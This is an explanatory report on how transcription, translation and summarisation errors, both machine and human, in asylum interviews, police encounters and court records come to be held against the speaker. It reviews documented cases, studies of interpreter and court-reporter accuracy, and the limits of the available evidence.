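# AI translation, transcription and summaries of testimony: how machine errors are attributed to the speaker

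## How does a spoken account become the record that is judged?

People who claim asylum, report a crime or testify in court give their accounts aloud, often in a language that the person judging them does not speak, but the judgment rests mostly on a written text. Interpreters, officials, lawyers and typists have always helped produce that text, and software now does part of their work. An AI intermediary is a system that transcribes, translates or summarises a person's account for whoever will judge it. The original speech is what the person said, in their own language. The record is the written text that the decision maker reads and cites as the person's account. A discrepancy is a difference between two versions of an account, whatever caused it. It can lead to an adverse credibility finding, which is a formal finding that the decision maker does not believe the person.

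Asylum claims depend on the record more than most proceedings do, because the applicant's story is often the only direct evidence, as the anthropologist Anthony Good (2025) points out in *Interpretation, Translation, and Confusion in Refugee Status Determination Procedures*. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, explains each refusal in a letter. In most of these letters, Good writes, the Home Office calls the story not credible, either because of alleged inconsistencies or because it conflicts with information about the applicant's home country.

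### From the screening interview to the appeal

Suppose a Tamil speaker fled his country after members of a militarised police force took him from his home and kept him overnight. In Britain he first tells this at a screening interview, where an official fills in an English form with his personal details and, briefly, his reasons for claiming. According to Good, the interpreter plays quite an active part at this stage, helping to clarify answers or shorten them to fit the form's small boxes. The first record of his account is therefore very compressed, and if he reads no English, he can check it only through what the interpreter tells him. There may be no audio recording either. EU law now requires member states to record asylum interviews, but the EU asylum agency's *Practical Guide on the Audio Recording of Personal Interviews* (EUAA, 2025) notes that this duty does not extend to registration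 and screening interviews.

The written application may be a questionnaire or a witness statement, which the claimant's solicitor usually drafts in English with the help of another interpreter. Some solicitors wait until after a refusal to take the statement. The usual check is read-back, in which the text is read to the speaker in their language for correction. Since November 2024, the tribunal that hears asylum appeals has required both the witness and the interpreter to sign that the statement was read back, if it is in English and the witness does not understand English. Machine translation can enter through the supporting documents, for which claimants must supply English translations. The Home Office's staff guidance, *Asylum interviews* (2025), does not require a qualified translator, though it suggests asking where a translation came from. Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, reports that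 in Austria both the authorities and the organisations that counsel applicants increasingly use automated translation, while applicants keep a right to human translation in the interview.

The main interview, which officials call the substantive interview, usually takes place months or even years after the screening. It is meant to establish the order of events and test whether the story is credible. A new interpreter attends. Home Office guidance tells interpreters to stay as close to verbatim as English allows and to speak in the first person, such as "I attended a demonstration", never "he said he attended a demonstration". So when the interviewer types the interpreter's sentence, it enters the transcript as the claimant's own, and nothing there shows that the interpreter chose the English words.

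The person who types the record also makes choices about wording. For *Linguistic, psychological and epistemic vulnerability in asylum procedures* (2020), Määttä, Puumala and Ylikomi filmed three asylum interviews in Finland and compared them with the written records and the decisions. The interviewing official typed each record in Finnish from the interpreter's words, and a different official used that record to decide the case. In one record, a Georgian man recounts an attack on his wife, who "was hit a little on the neck". Someone who reads only the record cannot know whether the husband, the interpreter or the official supplied "a little". British transcripts are not always word for word either. *Asylum interviews in the UK*, a pilot study from the University of Birmingham, reports that some consist only of the caseworker's notes.

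In the Finnish cases, the applicants heard the record translated aloud and could correct it, one of them at a second meeting because the interview had run past five hours. British interpreters no longer do this routinely, and Home Office guidance reserves it for exceptional circumstances. The claimant gets a transcript in English and can also get the audio. Staff are told to send the audio on request, and in its public guide, *Claim asylum in the UK*, the government promises it to everyone. The EU's written rules go further. The main parts of its asylum reform have applied since June 2026 (Stübinger 2026, *Screening und Asylverfahren in Deutschland*). Under the new rules, the authorities must normally let the applicant comment on the record, and if doubt remains about what the applicant said, the recording prevails.

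Speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into text in the same language, can replace the typing. The EUAA guide permits it and lists what the software should be able to do, including recognising the country's official language, which the interviewer and interpreter share. In an interpreted interview, the software therefore transcribes the interpreter, and the applicant's own words remain only in the audio file. Several EU states already use automatic transcription or software that converts names from one script to another, according to EuroMeSCo (2025), a research network on Euro-Mediterranean policy. An Italian draft decree of July 2024, which DataGuidance describes, would have speech recognition transcribe video-recorded interviews into Italian, followed by a read-back. But according to an undated page from the information service Refugee.Info, none of the commissions that hold these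 interviews could yet record them. In Britain, *Asylum* (Norris, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, stated that the Home Office used no AI for interpreting or translation but was exploring it.

A summary may now come between the transcript and the decision. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that since April 2026 all British asylum caseworkers have had a language model that summarises interview transcripts. Claimants may correct the transcript but never see the summary, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. Software may soon also help to find the discrepancies. A German government bill of August 2026, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), envisages applications that officials can use to check contradictory,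 incomplete or unusual statements, but leaves the decision to them.

If the Home Office refuses the Tamil speaker's claim, he can usually appeal to a judge. His barrister asks him to confirm that the interview transcript and the witness statement are true. Then a Home Office representative cross-examines him, typically for an hour or two, looking mainly for inconsistencies. By then at least three interpreters have worked on the case, including the one in the courtroom, and Good finds that five or more is common once solicitors and doctors have taken their own accounts. One interpreter may have called the militarised force "police" and another "army". One may have used "arrest" where another used "detention", because the Tamil word may not distinguish between them as English law does. The representative will present each difference as a discrepancy. Objections to the interpreting are unusual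 at hearings, partly because there is rarely an independent person in the room who knows both languages.

In the United States, an asylum claim passes from a border officer to an asylum officer and then to an immigration court. The Center for American Progress' *Improving Language Access in the U.S. Asylum System*, published around 2023, warned that an incorrect or incomplete version of the story can be difficult to correct later, no matter when it entered the file.

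### Police reports and court transcripts

The path from a police encounter to a report is much shorter. A witness or suspect speaks, an officer takes notes or a body-worn camera records the exchange, and the officer writes a report. A supervisor may review it, but usually wasn't there, and the speaker may not see it until after a prosecutor has relied on it. If the officer and the speaker share no language, an app on the officer's phone can translate both the questions and the answers, often with no bilingual person present to notice a mistake. A language model can also write the report, as Axon's Draft One does in draft form from body-camera audio. Justice agencies also hold recordings that nobody has time to translate by hand. The Ministry of Justice's *Using AI to analyse foreign language audio* (2026) describes British tests of AI transcription and translation on such recordings, and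 names slang, overlapping speech and poor acoustics as difficulties for mainstream tools.

In court more people are listening. A witness answers, an interpreter translates the answer, and a court reporter takes it down or a typist later works from the recording. A lawyer who knows the witness's language can object on the spot. But the transcript usually contains only the interpreter's version, and an appeal court works from the transcript. Speech recognition is attractive here largely because it saves labour. Simonotti, Pannitto and colleagues (2026), writing about collections of recorded speech for linguistic research, cite an estimate that transcribing the hardest group conversations by hand takes up to 47 times the length of the audio. A court or agency can use the software for a first draft and pay a person to correct it, but the transcript's accuracy then depends on how closely that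 person listens.

### How the software produces its text

Speech recognition software cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice contains at different pitches. It then uses a neural network, trained on many hours of speech paired with transcripts, to search for the most probable sequence of words given those measurements. Many current systems build that sequence piece by piece, so each piece depends on both the sound and the words already written. When the sound is poor, the surrounding words count for more. The resulting error is often a plausible word, such as "fifteen" for "fifty", so readers see no gap in the transcript. A separate step assigns each stretch of speech to a speaker, and a mistake there can turn an interviewer's suggestion into the claimant's statement.

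Machine translation converts text or speech from one language into another, using a network trained largely on sentences paired with their translations. The network converts a sentence into numbers, then writes the translation piece by piece, basing each piece on the original sentence and the translation so far. Languages differ in what a sentence has to specify. Finnish uses one pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she", so a system translating into English has to make a choice that the speaker didn't make. If the context doesn't help, the system chooses based on patterns in its training data. Those patterns come from the fewest examples in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training and testing. Speech translation often uses speech recognition to produce a transcript and then translates that transcript, including any mistakes in it.

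A language model is trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each possible next piece, and the software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Further training makes the model follow instructions. To get a summary, the software puts the transcript and an instruction into the passage, and the model continues from there. The whole transcript influences each new word, but no step in this basic procedure compares the finished summary with the transcript. The summary can therefore contain omissions, where content from the original is missing, or fabrications, often called hallucinations, where content has no basis in the original. The software commonly picks among likely continuations partly at random, so two runs on the same transcript can give different summaries. Many translation products now run on language models too.

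### Three causes of a discrepancy

The Tamil speaker's screening form records an arrest by police, while his interview transcript records detention by the army. He may have changed his account, either to strengthen a false claim or because he now dares to mention something he had held back. His memory may have varied. The Home Office warns in its own guidance that trauma affects recall, and that dates, frequencies and direct speech may not stay consistent throughout an account. Or he may have said the same thing both times, and an intermediary changed it.

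Even a competent intermediary can change a speaker's account. Good gives as examples dates in non-Gregorian calendars and family terms with no English counterpart, which two capable interpreters may legitimately translate differently. Speech recognition, machine translation and language models can introduce further changes. Many such changes are harmless. A material error is one that could change a finding, such as a wrong date, person, place or negation.

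The decision maker usually has only the texts, and all three causes look the same on paper. Home Office guidance requires interviewers to put significant contradictions to the claimant, which protects him when he has something to explain. But if the contradiction arose in the English, he can only answer that he said the same thing twice. Matching texts are also weaker evidence of a consistent account than they seem, because an interpreter or a summary can remove a contradiction that the speaker did produce.

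A second interpreter can listen to a recording of the original speech and establish whether an intermediary altered the account, but no recording can distinguish an invented story from a failing memory. Comparing accounts from two occasions also requires recordings of both. The EUAA guide acknowledges that when an applicant uses sign language, the audio captures only the interpreter's voice.

Suppose the judge decides that the man changed his story and writes that no soldiers ever held him. That finding can become an adjudicated fact, which later decision makers treat as settled. Further appeals in Britain concern points of law, although Good calls the boundary between law and fact hazy in asylum cases. These appeals mostly proceed without fresh evidence, the appellant rarely attends, and the courts do not normally provide an interpreter. By then, any uncertainty in the spoken exchanges may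 have become, in Good's words, "congealed, reified, or hidden" in the documents that the lawyers argue over.

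## In which cases was an AI error held against the speaker?

The best evidence comes from police stops, where two American courts excluded evidence that officers had obtained using Google Translate. The evidence is weaker for asylum claims, where an error can look like a lie. It consists of a few accounts from translators and advocates, nearly all from Respond Crisis Translation, a network of translators who work with migrants and asylum seekers.

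### Asylum claims

The most widely repeated case concerns a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan and applied for asylum in the United States. According to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), she told her interviewers that she had gone through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to say that other people were with her. A judge rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond, reviewed the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in the statement. Machine translation is known to make mistakes with pronouns. The two English texts before the judge did conflict, and only someone who could read the Pashto could see that the woman hadn't contradicted herself.

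Accounts of the case differ. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an anonymous translator described what seems to be the same case, but she called the language Dari and the case recent. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, which promotes the Rest of World article, mentions at least one Afghan claim rejected "in the past year", which also doesn't fit 2020. There may have been two cases, or people may remember one case differently. Respond also seems to count the woman among the clients who eventually won with its help, though it describes only the rejection.

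None of these accounts names the tool or makes clear who ran it. The AI Incident Database's entry, which shares the article's title, *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, lists the developer as unknown. It lists US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which employs asylum officers, as the tool's alleged user, and its only source is the article. The applicant or someone helping her could equally have run the tool. Respond Crisis Translation writes in *Lost in AI mistranslation* that asylum seekers often have to translate their own documents by machine because they cannot get human translators. If that happened here, the government may never have known that a machine had produced the statement.

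Commentators, including the Lowy Institute, still cite the case, but their citations add no evidence because the story goes back to Mirkhail and her colleagues. Her account deserves some weight because she works in Pashto and saw the documents. An outsider would need the ruling, the Pashto statement and the English translation to confirm that a machine made the error and that the judge relied on it.

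Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* reports that Carlos, an Afro-Indigenous asylum seeker from Brazil, spent months in US custody without language access or proper medical care before he sought the group's help. He speaks Portuguese, but according to the Guardian newspaper, a voice-translation tool could not follow his speech. Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, from September 2023, adds that he used a tablet and a translation app for his asylum papers and left detention in May 2020. A translator told Context that she thinks errors in those papers had prevented an earlier release. This is an informed guess, and none of these accounts establishes that an official compared two versions of his story and disbelieved him.

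In Respond's third case, a woman who had survived domestic violence told of abuse by "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but is also a common colloquial term for one's father. The software chose "my boss", and officials at first denied her asylum. Respond says that she later won. Al-Sibai's *ICE Is Using Busted Translation AI That Can't Understand Detainees* attributes the story to Ariel Koren, Respond's founder. The article says that immigration officials had instructions to use free programs such as Google Translate and Microsoft Translator, but it doesn't identify the app that made this error. It is unclear how the mistake led to the denial. The official may have disbelieved her because the translation contradicted another part of her file, or may have believed every word and judged a claim about a violent employer, which she had never made.

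Koren told Context about another woman, whose lawyers missed a crucial detail in her account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time. An applicant who first mentions such a detail at a later hearing may appear to have invented it.

Respond supplies human translators, does not use machine translation and campaigns against its unsupervised use. Its members have the language skills to find such errors and a reason to publicise the worst of them.

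### Police encounters

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself next to a bulldozer at his workplace in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. His Arabic caption wished people good morning, but Facebook's automatic translation rendered it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that police arrested him on suspicion of incitement because of the false translation and the bulldozer, a vehicle that attackers had used before. They discovered the mistake while interrogating him. According to The Independent, they released him after a few hours.

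No court ruled on the case, but the police admitted that the arrest was a mistake. Reports differ on what else they admitted. Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) states that police would neither confirm nor deny the further details reported by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, while The Independent relays Haaretz's statement that the district police had confirmed a translation error. The claim that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest also comes from Haaretz. The mistranslation is easier to verify, because a screenshot of it circulated. Readers of *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, examined the Arabic and disagreed about the cause of the error. Some thought the software had confused the verb with one that differs by a single letter and means "slaughter". Another found a rare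 dictionary sense of the word the man actually used, "to attack in the morning".

The police treated the machine translation of the man's Facebook caption as his own words, much as an asylum judge might treat translated testimony. The photograph then seemed to confirm the translation. He was lucky that somebody questioned him about the post within hours, while the original was still online.

*United States v. Cruz-Zamora* is much better documented, because both sides called witnesses and a judge wrote an opinion. On 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper named Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English, over a suspended registration. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen and answered aloud. Eventually Wolting asked to search the car. He remembered typing either "Can I search the car?" or "Can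 I search your car?", and he pointed to his eyes and then to the car. He testified that Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go". Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine in the car.

Cruz-Zamora asked the court to exclude the drugs because he had not understood that the trooper was asking for permission. Google Translate's Spanish for "Can I search the car?" was "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" Back-translation checks for errors by translating a sentence back into its original language. Here, Google Translate turned the Spanish back into "Can I find the car?" Sara Gardner, a professional interpreter, testified that the Spanish was literally correct but was not the question Wolting had meant to ask. She also counted nine times during the stop when Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand.

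The patrol car's camera recorded the driver's answers, but nobody kept the questions that Wolting typed or the Spanish that appeared on the screen. As a result, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, could not establish what the driver had said yes to. Because the government has to prove that consent to a search was unequivocal and specific, the missing questions hurt its case, and the judge excluded the drugs in June 2018.

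As a fallback, the government argued that Wolting had reasonably relied on Google's translation, since an officer who knows no Spanish cannot check a human interpreter's work either. The judge accepted that an officer might reasonably use the tool to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search, especially when he had more reliable options. In a similar case in 2017, a federal court in Texas held that an officer had reasonably relied on Google Translate, which had also given him an imprecise phrase, "Puedo buscar". The Kansas judge distinguished the Texas case because that officer had first asked in English, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk.

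The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post on an interpreter's blog, describes a similar stop in Pennsylvania in December 2018. A trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, passed a phone running Google Translate back and forth. The app left some of the driver's long answers untranslated, and its translation of one answer included the words "see a bear for the girl the suitcase". The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle but didn't use them. A court suppressed the evidence, and the Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld that decision in December 2021.

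In Kansas and Pennsylvania, the police held an unreliable exchange against the driver, and the courts later rejected that use of it. The drivers had advantages that few asylum applicants share. The state had to prove that the drivers had consented, whereas an asylum applicant normally has to prove her own case, and a doubtful exchange can count against her. The Kansas driver also had a recording that interpreters could study and a defence lawyer with good reason to ask them to.

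### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Recent reports show officials relying on machine translation and appeal courts arguing over mistranslation, but in separate cases. In October 2025, a Mandarin speaker appeared in San Francisco's immigration court, where nobody else present spoke his language. The judge told him through a machine translator that officers were going to arrest him, according to Respond Crisis Translation's *Unlawful arrest of Chinese asylum seeker forced to rely on Google Translate*. The episode is evidence that a court used machine translation in a serious matter, but not that the translation contained an error.

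Such use may well become more common in the United States. Local News Matters (2025) reports that after President Trump made English the official language in March 2025, the Justice Department told agencies to consider offering services only in English and to use automatic translation to save on interpreters. At a panel that October, Koren claimed that the authorities use mistranslations to justify deporting people. Respond writes that machine errors "often" lead to denials and is building a platform to track them, but it cites no individual case for that claim.

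Two US federal appeals court rulings from 2026 concern the kind of discrepancy that a machine could produce, though neither is known to involve one. In the first, Perez-Ramos had stated in a written declaration that attackers poured boiling water on her son's leg, but said at her hearing that they burned his foot. The Ninth Circuit (2026) held that such a trivial difference could not support an adverse credibility finding, especially when a translation error had possibly caused it. In April, the Sixth Circuit ruled against a man who blamed an interpreter for his inconsistent testimony and wanted his case reopened, according to the State Bar of Michigan's summary, *Deh v. Blanche* (2026).

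Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes a British tribunal judge who noticed a stray chatbot sentence in a witness's letter. The letter turned out to be a ChatGPT translation, but nobody argued that it deserved less weight for that reason. An Arizona judge, by contrast, counted the use of AI against the state. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the judge found no probable cause and released a man accused of drunk driving after learning that the officer had used an AI tool for the arrest report. The judge did not rule out the case returning to court, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

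### The 40 percent figure

A 40% error figure is often cited alongside the Afghan cases, but its meaning has changed with repetition. Muhammed Yaseen, a member of Respond's Afghan team, told Rest of World in 2023 that if "we rely on machines", he would expect at least 40% of decisions on refugees' asylum applications to be incorrect. He was making a prediction about a hypothetical system, based on tools he had tested, which failed on military ranks and on words for some relatives in Dari dialects. Respond kept the "if" in its own post.

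By September the claim no longer included that condition. Koren told Context that a translator in her group had estimated that 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on had run into problems because of machine translation. Context doesn't name him, so he may or may not be Yaseen. Yaseen's statement is about wrong decisions across all applications, while Koren's is about problems of any kind in one translator's cases, and a problem could be a misspelled name that was soon corrected. People also bring translators the files that have gone wrong, so even an accurate count of his cases would overstate how often machine translation causes problems in general. Neither statement comes with a count of cases or a definition of an error, and neither supports a claim that machine translation leads to wrong decisions in 40% of Afghan asylum cases.

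### Why the known cases give no rate

The rate at which AI errors lead to unfavourable findings is unknown, because no count exists of either those errors or the cases in which somebody used the tools. Rest of World found clear signs that machine translation was in use in the American immigration system but could not say how common it was.

The errors are even harder to count. An error is found only if the original survives and someone who knows both languages compares it with the translation. Usually something has already gone wrong by then, as it had for the Pashto speaker, and the applicant has to find a translator before she is deported. Absurd errors are easier to spot. Police caught a Utah draft report that said an officer had turned into a frog, but "we" in place of "I" is easy to miss because the sentence still makes sense. The known cases therefore leave out most of the plausible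 errors, as well as those that helped an applicant, who would have no reason to appeal. The three known denials could be a large share of the total or a tiny one.

Even if an error in the file were proven, someone would still have to show that the software made it, since a human translator or typist can also write "we" for "I". Shehadeh (2026) relays a practitioner's story of an applicant who gave the same account at two hearings but seemed inconsistent at only one, when the only difference was the interpreter. Even without the error, the decision might have gone the same way on other grounds.

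Official statistics don't show which cases were lost because of translation errors. *Deportation by Language* (Becker, 2026) compares outcomes by language in American immigration court data from 2000 to mid-2025. Speakers of the Mayan languages K'iche', K'anjob'al and Q'eqchi' lost between 83% and 87% of their asylum cases, compared with 74% for Spanish speakers and 58% for all applicants. Poor language services may explain part of that difference, but the data cannot separate them from other causes. Speakers of Mam, another Mayan language, lost only 50%, and Becker notes that many of them have their cases heard in San Francisco, where judges grant asylum unusually often. The courts have also probably recorded many Indigenous applicants as Spanish speakers. Becker writes that some of them may have lost because officials never realised that they could not communicate well in Spanish, and someone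 looking for translation errors would not start with their files.

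## What errors do human interpreters and court reporters make, and who is blamed for them?

Software is worse for the speaker than a human translator or typist only if it makes more errors, more harmful errors, or errors that are harder to find. Researchers have studied human error in asylum interviews, hospitals and courts, but they counted different things, so their figures can't be combined into a single error rate.

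### How often interpreters change what people say

Some of the best evidence on asylum interviews comes from Sweden. *Mediated communication with minors in asylum-seeking hearings* (Keselman, Cederborg and colleagues, 2008) compared the original and translated wording of interviews that 10 caseworkers conducted with 26 Russian-speaking minors through 17 interpreters. The interpreters were often inaccurate. Almost half of their misrepresentations altered the content, and a third changed the type of question. Suppose a caseworker asks "What happened next?" and the interpreter asks "Did they hit you?" If the child says yes, a caseworker who knows no Russian hears only "yes" in answer to an open question and can't tell that the interpreter changed it.

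These fractions are shares of the misrepresentations, not of everything the interpreters said. *Asylum-seeking minors in interpreter-mediated interviews* (Keselman, Cederborg and colleagues, 2010) found that interpreters rendered most of the children's answers accurately, but that mistranslations could substantially affect the fact-finding. An official may disbelieve an applicant over a single mistranslated date. According to Keselman's doctoral thesis, *Restricting participation*, interpreters sometimes held side conversations in one language in which they tried to exclude or discredit what the children said, often with the caseworker's tacit approval. Some children avoided questions that might reveal their age or origin, so interpreters didn't cause every gap in their accounts.

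*Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores, Abreu and colleagues, 2012) compared professional interpreters with ad hoc ones, such as relatives or untrained staff, using audio recordings of 57 visits to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professional interpreters took part in 20 visits and ad hoc interpreters in 27, while the other 10 had no interpreter. The researchers found 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% of them could have affected the patient's care. That share was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter.

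Training seems to make professional interpreters' errors much less serious. Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 studies in *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*. They report that 2% of the errors made by professionals with more than 100 hours of training were potentially harmful, against 12% for other professionals. These percentages don't show which group made more errors. They also depend on the sample. In an earlier study by Flores of only 13 encounters, 63% of the errors had potential consequences, according to another review, *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*. One interpreter left out questions about drug allergies, and another told a mother to put an antibiotic in her child's ears.

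These percentages can't be applied to asylum interviews, where the vocabulary and the stakes are different. The gap between trained and untrained interpreters is more useful, because asylum systems often don't require training. *Defining the role of the UK asylum interpreter* (Williamson, 2024) reports that Britain has no standard training or accreditation for asylum interpreters, and that its only quality checks cover those who work at appeal hearings. Claimants have usually had two interviews before they reach an appeal.

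### Court reporters and African American English

American certifying bodies require court reporters to be 95% or 98% accurate, but the tests don't cover non-standard dialects. For *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues tested 27 court reporters in Philadelphia, a third of the official pool, on African American English, which has its own consistent grammar.

Nine native speakers recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The reporters heard each sentence twice, at high volume, and had ten seconds to write it down. They got 82.9% of the words right but only 59.5% of the sentences, because a sentence with one wrong word counted as wrong. None of them reached 95%. In 31% of the 2,241 transcriptions, the errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where it happened. For example, "He don't be in that neighborhood" means that he isn't usually there. One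 reporter wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood", which changes the person and the time, removes the negation, and could erase an alibi.

The sentences were chosen to include difficult grammar, and the reporters heard them without the context that a trial provides, so 31% is not an error rate for ordinary testimony. Poor sound doesn't explain the result, since the reporters said the audio was better than what they hear in court. Neither the reporters' race nor their years on the job made a significant difference. In a blog post about the experiment, also titled *Testifying While Black*, Jones and Kalbfeld add that courts officially encourage reporters to ask for clarification but strongly discourage it in practice.

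The same post describes conversations afterwards in which many of the reporters wished the speakers spoke "better" English, and some assumed from the voices alone that the speakers were criminals. The reporters were professionals who wanted to improve, but they blamed the speakers for sentences they themselves had failed to understand.

AI does not remove this disadvantage. *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (Walker, 2026) compared private transcription services that use people with ones that use AI. Both kinds made more mistakes with Black English than with standard American English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in legally important ways.

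### Omissions, edits and typing errors

Error counts don't explain why a competent interpreter leaves things out. The linguist Simo Määttä, who also works as an interpreter in Helsinki, kept notes on police and asylum interviews that he interpreted between Finnish and French or English. The police didn't record these interviews, so nobody can check his notes, but few other researchers get access to such interviews.

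Määttä (2015) writes in *Interpreting the discourse of reporting* that fatigue causes many omissions. Interpreters rarely get enough breaks, and they summarise partly to keep their concentration. Interpreters also favour sentences that are easy to type, because the interviewer is typing during the interview. Officers shorten accounts too, particularly when they think a claim is weak, and sometimes because they want to leave in time for an ice hockey match. Wrong names and dates are not uncommon in the resulting transcripts.

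In January 2015, a French-speaking minor said that he and others had cried when they realised that a woman was their sister, but the typed record had "aunt". Määttä told the officer that he had said "sister", and the officer corrected it. In a telephone interview in April 2013, an asylum seeker said that people would kill his or her sister, but the officer typed that they would threaten her. The asylum seeker objected when Määttä translated the record aloud. The officer replied that this was what was in the record and did not change it. If the applicant mentions a death threat at the next interview, it will look like an exaggeration.

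Interpreters who point out errors take a risk. Määttä once corrected a transcript and believes this saved an asylum seeker from a fast-track procedure and expulsion, but her lawyer told him that correcting errors wasn't his job. Some interpreters signal an obvious mistake only by changing their tone or looking hard at the speaker, which doesn't work over the telephone.

An interpreter in Britain gave Shehadeh a similar account of working under time pressure. The interpreter said that interpreters are expected to work quickly through complex testimony with no material to prepare from, so they leave out and edit parts of it and put fluency before precision. The interpreter thought such errors would mean automatic failure in a professional examination. This account comes from one anonymous person, and Shehadeh was a school pupil who interviewed only four sources, but it fits Määttä's notes.

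Interpreting can also shorten an account before anyone translates it. Officials tell applicants to give short answers so that the interpreter can keep up. An interpreter told Good that this favours the Home Office, because people lose track and "they will say less than they mean to say".

Interpreters also add things. In one interview that Määttä and colleagues filmed in Finland, an Iraqi woman described an attack by her husband. The interpreter asked whether he had hit her in the face. She answered that he had pushed her and showed the movement with her hands. The interpreter repeated his own version, she continued, and the record quotes her as saying "my husband has hit me in the face". The wall she fell against was also changed to a door. Yet the interpreter's questions also helped her get through a painful account while the official looked at the screen, and the Finnish authorities accepted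 her claim.

An interpreter who keeps every fact may still change how the speaker sounds. Määttä cites work by Susan Berk-Seligson and Sandra Hale, who study court interpreting, on how interpreters omit discourse markers, small words such as "well" that carry little content but convey hesitation or attitude. One interpreter admitted to Good that they tidied up ungrammatical speech to avoid looking like a bad interpreter, then worried that the applicant would seem less credible if the next interpreter didn't do the same. In an Austrian interview that Good discusses, an exasperated applicant answered, "I tell you I don't know the name of the river!", but the official heard only, "I don't know the name."

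### When two correct translations conflict

Better training wouldn't prevent discrepancies between two correct translations. Good saw a Home Office representative ask a Tamil man when he had reached Colombo. The man said 21 September 1999. The representative pointed out that his interview record had August. The man agreed it was August, then went back to September, and finally said he must have forgotten.

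Good suspects that the man meant Avani, a month in the Tamil calendar that runs from mid-August to mid-September, so one interpreter could reasonably call it August and another September. If the man was also giving the day by the Tamil calendar, both English dates were wrong, because 21 Avani falls in early September. His solicitor, who spoke Tamil, was in the room but didn't seem to notice the problem. The judge was open to the idea of a misunderstanding, but nobody explained it.

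Family terms cause similar trouble. Tamil has one word for an older brother, *annan*, and another for a younger one, *tampi*, but no general word for "brother". Both words also cover certain cousins. At a hearing, the interpreter asked a man whether he had an *annan* or a *tampi* in the Tamil Tigers, the separatist group. He said he had one of each, which the interpreter translated as "two brothers". The record of his earlier interview mentioned only one, and the Home Office representative stressed this discrepancy in closing. If the interpreter at that interview had used only one of the two words, both of the man's answers could have been accurate.

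Words for body parts matter because officials compare accounts of torture with scars. The everyday Tamil word *kal* means both "foot" and "leg", and in one appeal a judge remarked on an ambiguity about where on his lower limbs a man had bayonet wounds. Shehadeh gives an Arabic example, in which a lawyer discovered that an interpreter had translated *bab*, which can mean "door" or "gate", as "gate" when the speaker meant "door". The error prolonged an already difficult case.

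Good often has to infer what happened, because he had access to the hearing and the English interview record but usually not to the Tamil words from the interview. His examples therefore show that these discrepancies could arise even if the speaker was consistent, but they don't establish that each of these men was.

### How the speaker gets the blame

For *Interpretation in Asylum Hearings*, Kamil (2024) observed appeals by speakers of Sorani, a Kurdish language, at the asylum tribunal in Glasgow. One man said he had carried a placard at a demonstration, but the interpreter said he had carried "a band". The judge didn't know what that meant and asked for a picture, which showed a printout of an Iranian flag with a red cross on it. The error did no obvious harm because the translation made so little sense that the judge asked about it.

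A more plausible error reached an appeal hearing. A Home Office representative reminded an appellant of an interview answer in which a mother had supposedly told her daughter, "I will kill you like your sister". The appellant replied that the mother had been helping her daughter to escape and had warned her that she would be killed as her sister had been. The two sentences are similar in English, but the interview version makes the mother a murderer rather than a rescuer. The representative then asked whether the appellant had confirmed understanding the interpreter at the interview. The appellant said yes, but another interpreter had later explained how the answers had come out in English, and many of them had been amended.

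The representative's question doesn't address the problem, because someone can understand every word an interpreter says in Sorani and have no idea what the interpreter is saying in English. In another of Kamil's hearings, a man said he carried his identity card because one might need it, "just like here in the UK", and the interpreter said "unlike here in the UK". The man knew enough English to catch the mistake and ask for a correction. Kamil doesn't report how any of these appeals ended, so it is unclear whether the errors affected the decisions.

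In the refusal letters that Good has read, the Home Office explicitly blames the applicant. A 14-year-old Tamil boy had told officials about an uncle who lived nearby when the boy was ten. The Home Office argued that a real nephew would have known whether the man was his mother's or his father's relative, and concluded that the "uncle" was an agent who had helped him leave Sri Lanka. Tamil has three words that can mean "uncle", and they don't divide uncles into maternal and paternal as English does. Good writes that the boy must have used one of these words, so his original answer would have specified the relationship. That information was lost in translation, and the Home Office counted its absence against the boy.

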